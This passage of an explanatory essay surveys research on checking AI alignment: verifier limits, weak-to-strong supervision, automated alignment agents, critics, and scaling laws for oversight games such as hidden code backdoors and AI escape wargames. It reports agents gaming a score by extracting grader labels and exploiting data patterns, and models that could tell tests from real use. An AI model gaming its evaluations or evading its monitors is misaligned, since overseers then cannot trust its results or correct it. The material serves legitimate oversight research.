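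- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal's theorem is that no procedure can have all three, although any two are possible.

| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and generality | Tractability | Check every case in a network, however long it takes |
| Soundness and tractability | Generality | Certify a network of fixed size for a limited range of inputs |
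| Generality and tractability | Soundness | Approve any model that gets a high score from a learned reward model |

One argument for the theorem is about computing time. The number of cases in a network can grow exponentially, as in the example with 2ⁿ cases, and computer scientists widely believe that no method can always avoid this. For systems that can run any program with unlimited memory, no general procedure exists, however long it runs. Real models have limited memory, so this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to them.

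Another argument uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks with identical outputs can still differ in how aligned they are, and argues that a sound verifier will be wrong about one of them because it has to treat them alike.

The theorem assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, but also that systems which compute exactly the same thing can differ in alignment. No property can meet both conditions. Lean would accept a theorem with contradictory conditions, because anything follows from a contradiction. Also, most of the evidence Agarwal cites is about systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, so they don't compute the same thing.

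Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two systems may agree on all of those but differ on others. This does limit testing, but a proof can avoid the limit by reasoning from the program itself. That is how the proofs about the 123 libraries cover more inputs than anyone could try.

The theorem's conclusion still holds despite these problems, because the argument about computing time is enough by itself to rule out having all three properties. But the limit may matter less to developers than it seems to, because generality requires the procedure to recognise every aligned system, while a developer needs only one system that it can certify. Omohundro similarly argues that no procedure can verify every program, but engineers can write programs with verification in mind and reject those they can't verify. Agarwal accepts that a procedure can be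 sound and fast if it may reject some good systems, though these might include all the most capable ones.

Developers who give up soundness instead can still get a statistical guarantee. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With 30,000 tests, that is 1 in 10,000, which would still allow 1,000 failures in ten million uses. The calculation requires the tests to be a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, and it doesn't hold if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

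## What supervision by weaker models achieves

A claim such as "this model is honest" has no accepted specification, so a proof can't settle it. A weaker model can still assess the claim, and developers can use its assessment in two ways.

A weaker model can act as a judge or critic of a stronger model's work, with people relying on its assessment of each piece. It can also act as a teacher, labelling a set of examples that developers use to train the stronger model. Suppose a weak model can tell honest transcripts from dishonest ones 80 per cent of the time. As a judge, it gets one transcript in five wrong. A stronger model trained on its labels classifies transcripts itself and may be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

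The stronger student gains accuracy, but it isn't automatically trustworthy, even if developers trust the weak model that supervises it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues assume that the student starts out with no long-term goals of its own.

### How a student can outperform its teacher

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. By the end, a strong model may already distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones, along with thousands of other distinctions it can make. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which distinction the developer wants, and they can do that even if many are wrong.

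Whether a weaker model can successfully supervise a stronger one depends on the kind of errors the weaker model makes. Suppose the weaker model labels 1,000 transcripts and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random, about four in five labels will be correct in any large group of similar transcripts. For a stronger model that recognises which transcripts are similar, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is then the correct one, so it could label nearly every new transcript correctly.

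Now suppose the teacher makes all 200 errors because it calls a dishonest reply honest whenever the reply contains an apology. The student can fit every label by learning the same rule, and it will then mislabel about 20 per cent of new transcripts. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is close to 1 with random errors and 0 with the apology rule, although both teachers are equally accurate.

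Human errors on hard-to-supervise tasks are closer to the apology case.

### OpenAI's experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested how much of this happens in practice. They trained small teacher models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pre-train as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer).

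Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by amounts that varied widely between tasks. On the language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. In chess, students recovered more than 40 per cent of it when teacher and student were close in size, and almost none with the smallest teachers. In reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20, even when teacher and student were close in capability.

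The reward modelling result is the most worrying of the three because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without better methods, training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

One of their improvements encourages the student to trust its own judgement. Ordinary training pushes the student's answer towards the teacher's probability. The "confidence loss" pushes it towards a mixture:

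target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a reply a 0.7 probability of being honest, while the student's prediction leans towards dishonest and is rounded to 0. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so training now favours the student's prediction. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, training this way raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

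The method makes sense only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its weaker supervisor. It didn't help in every case. The research group EleutherAI later tried several changes to weak-to-strong training, and only this method showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the conversation text, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the best point brought the PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that point required checking against correct labels.

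### When the student copies the teacher's errors

Training a student for too long can make it less accurate. With large capability gaps, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise as the student learned the task, then fall as it learned the teacher's errors, all before it had gone through the training examples once. With unlimited examples, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce its teacher exactly, and the PGR would be zero.

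The researchers also varied the teacher's errors while keeping its accuracy the same. In one test on science questions, the teacher was a cut-down version of the student, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes and barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match that teacher's accuracy, the student was far more accurate than the labels.

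In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence that gave away the teacher's answer. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

The more accurate of two teachers is therefore not always the better choice for a developer. A teacher that is right 85 per cent of the time but always fails on apologies may produce a worse student than one that is right 75 per cent of the time and fails at random. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple linear students. The result depends on the part of the teacher's error that survives the student's training, which can differ greatly between teachers with similar raw errors.

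Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which teacher is better. However, little information is missing, and a limited number of correct labels can supply it. This is encouraging where experts can provide some reliable answers, but it doesn't help with questions that the experts also get wrong.

### Why the effect depends on pre-training

If weak labels mainly bring out what a student has already learned, they should fail on a student that hasn't learned much. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on checkpoints saved during pre-training, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint on preference labels from a model with about a billion parameters.

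The earliest versions of the student models, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, couldn't beat their teacher. Later versions did, but the improvement levelled off even though pre-training continued. The students did best when a simple linear test could read the relevant concept from their internal activity, and this predicted success better than the usual measure of progress in pre-training.

Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of the process. A student that starts from random settings learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If pre-training has brought it close enough to the right answer, weak labels can pull it closer still, but only up to a point. Their upper limit on the squared distance that remains includes the term

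2φ² / μ²

where φ is the bias that the teacher's errors add to training and μ is the strength of the pull towards the right answer. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, whereas training for longer leaves it unchanged.

The mathematics uses a standard statistical procedure as a stand-in for pre-training, and the experiments covered only reward modelling. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of training. It studies reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that the model generates itself. Success depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Models that failed had often memorised answers. Training them on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed this, while running the reinforcement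 learning for longer was unlikely to help.

Training on weak labels can also damage what a model learned in pre-training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* suggests that a student may drift towards features specific to the teacher's dataset. Its remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student for moving too far from its original internal representations. This usually, but not always, helped the student on new data. One student beat its teacher by 0.33 points on the kind of data it had trained on but did 2.61 points worse than the teacher on another set of questions about helpfulness. Testing that student only on familiar data would have made the training look successful.

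### Nine AI agents work on the problem

By 2026, researchers were using weak-to-strong training to test whether AI could do alignment research. In their April study, Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion.

The team built three datasets for binary prediction tasks: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. Each also had a test set that was harder or came from a different source. The agents did their research on the chat data, which the team considered hardest to cheat on.

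Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. They shared findings on a forum and could use each other's code. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Because the agents had much more working time than the two people, the comparison is better evidence of what that much money can buy than of whether agents or people are better researchers.

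Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

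One method, which scored 0.78, works out how far to believe each label. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, with several wordings and in both orders, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on similar examples. Say the student gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher chose B and is right 60 per cent of the time on such pairs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

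(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The method therefore trains the student to favour A, against the teacher's label. If the teacher were right 90 per cent of the time, the result would be 0.31, and the method would train the student to favour the teacher's label instead. After training, the student's improved answers replace its original ones in the calculation, and the process repeats.

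The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on the other datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still twice the human result on code. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much poorer for code.

Finally, the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They say the gain was small because the model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the student had given reply A only a 52 per cent chance,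 the result would have been 0.42, and the method would have kept the teacher's label.

This was one trial of one idea, and it used a crude method to elicit the model's preference, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work at scale. There is no evidence yet that they can.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents extracted correct labels from the grading service and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also exploited patterns in the data. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The solutions in the coding task came from several AI models, and an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually correct.

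Other agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions made the test set "essentially" a validation set. Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods, so it overstates how well the chosen method works. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With a higher limit, the agents rationed their attempts.

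Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The usual way to expose a shortcut is to test the method on unfamiliar data, where the shortcut should stop working, but this would not have caught them all. The most common answer tends to be right in other mathematics competitions too, so methods that relied on such patterns still scored well. Someone had to look at what a method did to see that it wasn't weak-to-strong training at all.

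Wen and colleagues recommend having agents work on several datasets and then testing their ideas on new ones. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

### A held-out score in place of a reviewer

In most of this study, a score on hidden labels replaced human review. The researchers didn't have to decide which of the agents' ideas sounded promising or whether an agent had correctly explained its success. Some ideas they had expected to fail succeeded. They used their own judgement before the research, when they designed the datasets, and afterwards, when they checked that high scores were legitimate.

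The score required correct labels, which weak-to-strong training is meant to do without. Using them to compare methods is reasonable, but the results so far give little reason to expect a method to work equally well on questions that people can't answer. When the researchers applied the agents' two methods to other small datasets, the results ranged from nearly full recovery to a student that was worse than before, and the production trial showed no clear gain.

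Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Developers could test this on projects where experts agree about what was reasonable. But on a hard-to-supervise question, a high performance gap recovered (PGR) might only mean that the student had learned the experts' mistake.

The study therefore strengthens the case for automating crisp research more than it extends human checking to fuzzy research. Anthropic suggests that the main difficulty may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

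### Criticism instead of labels

A weak model may help even when it can't give a reliable verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the weak model comment on the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. They argue that this is easier than labelling because a critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case or a condition that the answer ignored. The critic doesn't need to solve the problem, know the right answer or find every error, since the strong model supplies the missing knowledge.

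The first experiments involved no training of the strong model. On competition mathematics, a weak model that solved 40 per cent of the problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7 to 75 per cent, a difference of two problems out of only 60. The gain was larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, with the score rising from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent.

Some of that gain may come simply from having a second try. Jin and colleagues compared critiques of different quality by counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded:

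| | Difficult science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model without critiques | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| With a harmful critique, where one existed | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| With a randomly chosen critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| With a critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Harmful critiques eliminated the benefit on the science questions, but most of it remained on the instructions, even with critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one elsewhere. Revising an answer probably helps whatever the critic says, but the researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so they can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of the critique.

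The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a good critique. For each question, the strong model wrote several answers, the weak model criticised them, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent on instructions. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent but fell to 39.3 by the end of training.

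The filter relies on knowing which revised answers are correct. Jin and colleagues present critiques as suitable for tasks without reliable labels, but their training experiments don't yet cover such tasks. Even if a weak model's comments help a strong model improve its safety assessment, people still have to decide whether to believe that assessment.

A weak model can also pass on what it has learned without passing on its limitations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent on a mathematics competition. A larger model that already scored 56.7 per cent fell to about 50 when it learned to imitate the small one.

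They then had the larger model learn only what had changed in the small one. For each possible next word, or piece of a word, they calculated

signal = log(probability after training / probability before training)

If training raised the small model's probability of a step from 10 to 30 per cent, the signal for that step is about +1.1. If training lowered the probability of another step from 60 to 40 per cent, the signal is about −0.4, even though that step is still the small model's most probable one. With this signal, the larger model reached 63.1 per cent. But the small model had learned from problems with checkable answers, so the technique extends the benefit of a reliable reward to the larger model but doesn't provide one for work that lacks checkable answers.

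### How far the analogy with human supervisors holds

All these experiments use a small model in place of a person. Burns and colleagues warn of two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

A superhuman model may predict people's errors very well, because it will probably have read an enormous amount of human writing, including human mistakes. The strong models in the experiments had no particular training in imitating small models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, which would be reassuring if it also held for human teachers. The test that revealed the teacher's answer to the student shows what could happen if it doesn't. A student might learn to predict what the reviewer would say instead of judging whether an experiment is valid, and reviewers might not notice because it would agree with them.

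The other difference is that the strong models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. Their pre-training data almost certainly included simple science questions like those in the experiments. A future model might work out for itself how to spot a flaw in a safety argument that no person has ever spotted, and weak labels might not bring out that ability as easily.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6 per cent of pictures correctly. The students had previously learned only from unlabelled pictures. The larger student reached 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 0.42. So a student doesn't need to have seen people perform the task. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that it probably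 does need to have learned the relevant distinctions, and it is easier to learn to tell dog breeds apart from raw data than to learn whether a test for scheming is valid.

People might avoid giving wrong labels by labelling only the cases they find easy. Burns and colleagues also tested a version of this, using only correct labels. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Results were better on language tasks, where large models often did well after training on easy examples alone.

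Researchers could test the analogy more directly by replacing the small model with people, so that the supervisor's mistakes are at least human ones. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise today's best models and checking whether the results look similar.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A weak judge has no student to correct its mistakes, so it is useful only if it notices the stronger model's errors. Two models trained on much the same text may both miss the errors that people also miss.

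Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. It has to allow for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. For yes-or-no questions, its simplest form is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

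Suppose an author and a reviewer each get 20 per cent of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions, and the similarity is 0. Both are wrong on only 4 per cent, so the reviewer catches four in five of the author's errors by disagreeing with them. If they agree on 92 per cent of questions instead, the similarity is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. Both are now wrong on 16 per cent, so the reviewer, though just as accurate, catches only one in five of the author's errors, a quarter as many as before.

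The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues used it to compare nine AI judges with 39 models whose answers they marked. The judges, which had no answer key, gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

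Choosing a judge from another company doesn't ensure an independent opinion, because judges also favoured unrelated models that made similar mistakes.

Similarity between teacher and student is a disadvantage too. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. This relationship was weaker, but still present, after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, while their teachers, specially trained for the tasks, scored 79.2 per cent. Students trained on correct labels instead reached 86.3 per cent.

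The students also learned some things from their teachers that they wouldn't have learned from correct labels. On questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42 per cent of the time. Weak labels therefore do more than bring out existing knowledge, and the usual ceiling is too low. A student that could combine everything the teacher and the student trained on correct labels got right would score 89.2 per cent. With that score as the ceiling, the average PGR falls from 0.46 to 0.33.

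Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They worry that people will rely more on AI reviewers as errors become harder to spot, just as those reviewers become less independent. The earlier finding that several AI systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors shows that variety still helps, but developers can't count on it to help as much with future models.

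The evidence is correlational, comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, and covers only models from early 2025 or before. The comparison of 130 models grouped each model with others of similar ability, so it doesn't show how many blind spots a trusted weaker model shares with a much stronger one.

Developers could measure that directly, at least for known kinds of flaw, by giving both models research problems with such flaws and counting how many both miss.

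## How far the aids reach as the gap grows

A reviewer that can check the work of today's strongest model will soon have to check the work of a stronger one. How long an aid stays useful depends on how quickly its accuracy falls as the capability gap widens, and most experiments have tested only a few gap sizes.

### Elo ratings for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, covered a range of gaps by treating oversight as a game. A player called the Guard tries to oversee a usually more capable player called Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has an Elo rating, as in chess, for how well it plays each role. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then

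P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 1 in 2 chance of winning. This falls to 1 in 11 if Houdini is 400 points ahead, and to 1 in 101 if it is 800 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern. In the oversight games, the relative steepness of the two sides' lines matters most. If the Guard's line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both sides improve together.

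The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when Houdini is 400 points of general ability ahead of the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction that Houdini has added to a program | 10.0% |
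| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues mention, but at this gap the judge did barely better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The other games have a much lower baseline, because a Guard playing at random would almost never win them.

The trend in debate is more encouraging. More capable models were better judges but won no more often as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' result because debaters argue against each other. That result is therefore weak evidence about a very persuasive AI with no equal to oppose it.

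In Backdoor Code, Houdini's line was steeper than the Guard's. To win, Houdini had to write a backdoor that passed the program's original tests, gave a wrong output on an input Houdini chose, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models. The result may therefore exaggerate how quickly detection gets harder once every model can write a working backdoor.

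The size of the gap may also matter less than these curves suggest. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and its judge only 12.5 per cent, yet debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. On programming problems, two gpt-oss models were only about nine points apart, and debate made no measurable difference. The tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results fit the researchers' view that the critic's advantage in checking matters more than its advantage in solving.

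### Several small steps instead of one

A trusted model could oversee one that is only slightly stronger, which would then oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they count it as a success only if every step succeeds. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

In this example, the target model is 800 points above the first overseer. We assume that the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, because checking is easier than deceiving, and that ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. If the gap is divided into n equal steps, Houdini's lead at each step is 800/n − 400 points.

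| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is safer, but crossing the gap takes more of them. Four steps work best here, and the chain still fails two times in three.

If the Guard has no advantage against an equal, splitting the gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. A single step of 800 points succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while two steps of 400 points succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. However small the steps are, each succeeds at most half the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case. Nested oversight can therefore help only if the overseer already has an advantage against an equal. That is a problem for judging what an experiment means, because checking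 may be almost as hard as doing the work.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps in their games and calculated the rest by assuming the steps were independent. They told the models to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Chatbot Arena measures which replies people like, which is only a rough guide to ability.

For honest mistakes, the estimates could be too high or too low. An AI that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it, so oversight may be easier than in Mafia. But the researchers could tell who had won each game, whereas on a hard-to-supervise task people may never find out that the overseer was wrong.

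### Ten models that vouch for each other

The same multiplication applies to a series of safety assessments. Suppose each model helps to assess its successor, and each assessment is right with probability 0.95. If ten assessments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To get back to 95 per cent for the whole chain, each assessment would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

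Shared errors at first seem to improve the figure. Suppose all ten assessments rely on one theory and are all wrong if it is false. If the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false and nothing else can go wrong, each assessment is still right 95 per cent of the time, and so is the whole chain. If the theory has a 3 per cent chance of being false and independent mistakes account for the rest of each assessment's 5 per cent error rate, the whole chain is right about 79 per cent of the time.

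Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy of adding a second reviewer. Suppose the 5 per cent is the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe model, and a second reviewer is just as reliable. If their errors are independent, both go wrong at the same step only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chain of ten succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer misses four in five of the errors that the first one misses, the chain succeeds only 66 per cent of the time. The developer could not tell which case applied just from seeing the two reviewers agree.

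The original figure of 60 per cent also rests on the assumption that every mistake is final. If later models caught half of the mistaken approvals before they did any harm, the figure would rise to 78 per cent. But a model that learned from its predecessor's labels may have learned to miss the same mistakes.

Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this kind of risk as a half-life, the time after which the chance of having avoided a failure drops to one half. If each step fails with probability p, the half-life in steps is

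log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

or about 13.5 steps for p = 0.05. For a developer that builds a new model every four months, that is four and a half years. If it builds one every two months and its assessments are no more reliable, it is a little over two.

Developers seem to be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that faster cycles leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

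### Converting better checking into months

Elo points are hard to plan around, so the following illustration, which is not a forecast, converts an aid's benefit into time. It measures a piece of work by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

METR uses the same unit. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI completes with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

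Suppose people on their own can reliably check AI work that would take a person up to one week, and a critic raises this to four weeks. The critic multiplies the checkable length by m = 4. AI needs two more doublings to reach the new limit, so the critic extends the checkable period by about seven months. In general,

months gained = 3.6 × log₂ m

A tenfold improvement adds 12 months, and a hundredfold improvement adds 24. The second factor of ten would probably be much harder to achieve than the first, but it adds only another 12 months.

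The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published several estimates for different periods, which give quite different results:

| Trend in AI's task length | Doubling time | Gain if m = 4 | Gain if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 6.5 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| Since 2023 (January estimate) | 4.3 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 7 months | 12 months |
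| Since 2024 (January estimate) | 2.9 months | 6 months | 10 months |

An aid that extends human checking fourfold gains more time on the slowest trend than a tenfold aid does on the fastest. Some of the variation between trends comes from METR's choice of tasks. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

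Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length, so the conversion is more reasonable for projects that take days, provided the pattern continues beyond the tasks in the set.

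### When the aid improves too

The calculation so far assumes that the aid stays the same. But most of the aids are AI models, so the length of work people can check with them should also grow as the models improve.

Say that people with an aid can check work four times as long as AI can do, and that this checkable length doubles every 7.2 months, half as fast as AI's task length. After t months the lead is

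4 × 2^(t/7.2) / 2^(t/3.6) = 4 × 2^(−t/7.2)

which falls to 1 after 14.4 months. Other growth rates give very different answers:

| Checkable length doubles every | A fourfold lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.2 months |
| 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 5 months | 26 months |
| 4 months | 6 years |
| 3.6 months | Indefinitely |

Doubling every five months rather than every four makes a difference of nearly four years of checkable research, but nobody can measure growth that precisely. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's own doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, or roughly three and a half to five months.

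Some evidence suggests the aids could keep up. In three of the four oversight games, the Guard's skill rose faster with general ability than Houdini's did. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the pairs in which debate helped were also the most capable. However, they cite earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique.

Human checkers don't double in number or ability every few months. An aid can make up for some weakness in the judge, as when the proposer's reply in a debate offset a cut in the judge's reasoning, but there is no evidence that it can do so indefinitely. Hiring helps with the volume of work, but not nearly enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that recorded staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September. At METR's rate, the length of task AI can complete would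 have grown almost fivefold in those eight months.

### Why nobody knows m

No experiment has measured m for alignment research. Studies of critics usually report the share of errors people find in work of a given length, which can't be converted into a multiple of length without further data.

Researchers could measure m by giving reviewers AI projects that represent a day, a week and a month of human work, some with known flaws. They would find the longest projects on which reviewers still caught, say, 80 per cent of the flaws, first without the aid and then with it. Dividing the second length by the first gives m. It could be less than 1, since people in one of the earlier studies caught fewer of a model's mistakes when they had AI help. An aid that halved the checkable length would shorten the period by 3.6 months.

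Even a good measurement would apply mainly to crisp work, because task length is a poor guide to how hard fuzzy work is to do or to check. For example, a week spent debugging a training run and a week spent deciding whether a test measures honesty are not equally easy to review. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is an important part of alignment research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

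Agents' success rates vary widely within AI companies too. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed in 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models for users. They succeed in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is much shorter than METR's 27 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that the OpenAI figure has grown much more slowly than forecast.

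Slower growth would make any aid last longer. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. If that length doubled only once every seven months, a fourfold aid would last 14 months instead of seven.

But people have to check all the work AI submits, including the work it gets wrong. An agent that can reliably complete only 16-minute tasks may still hand in what looks like a month of research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. People could therefore lose the ability to check AI's work in some kinds of research before AI is any good at them.

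### Forecasts with dates

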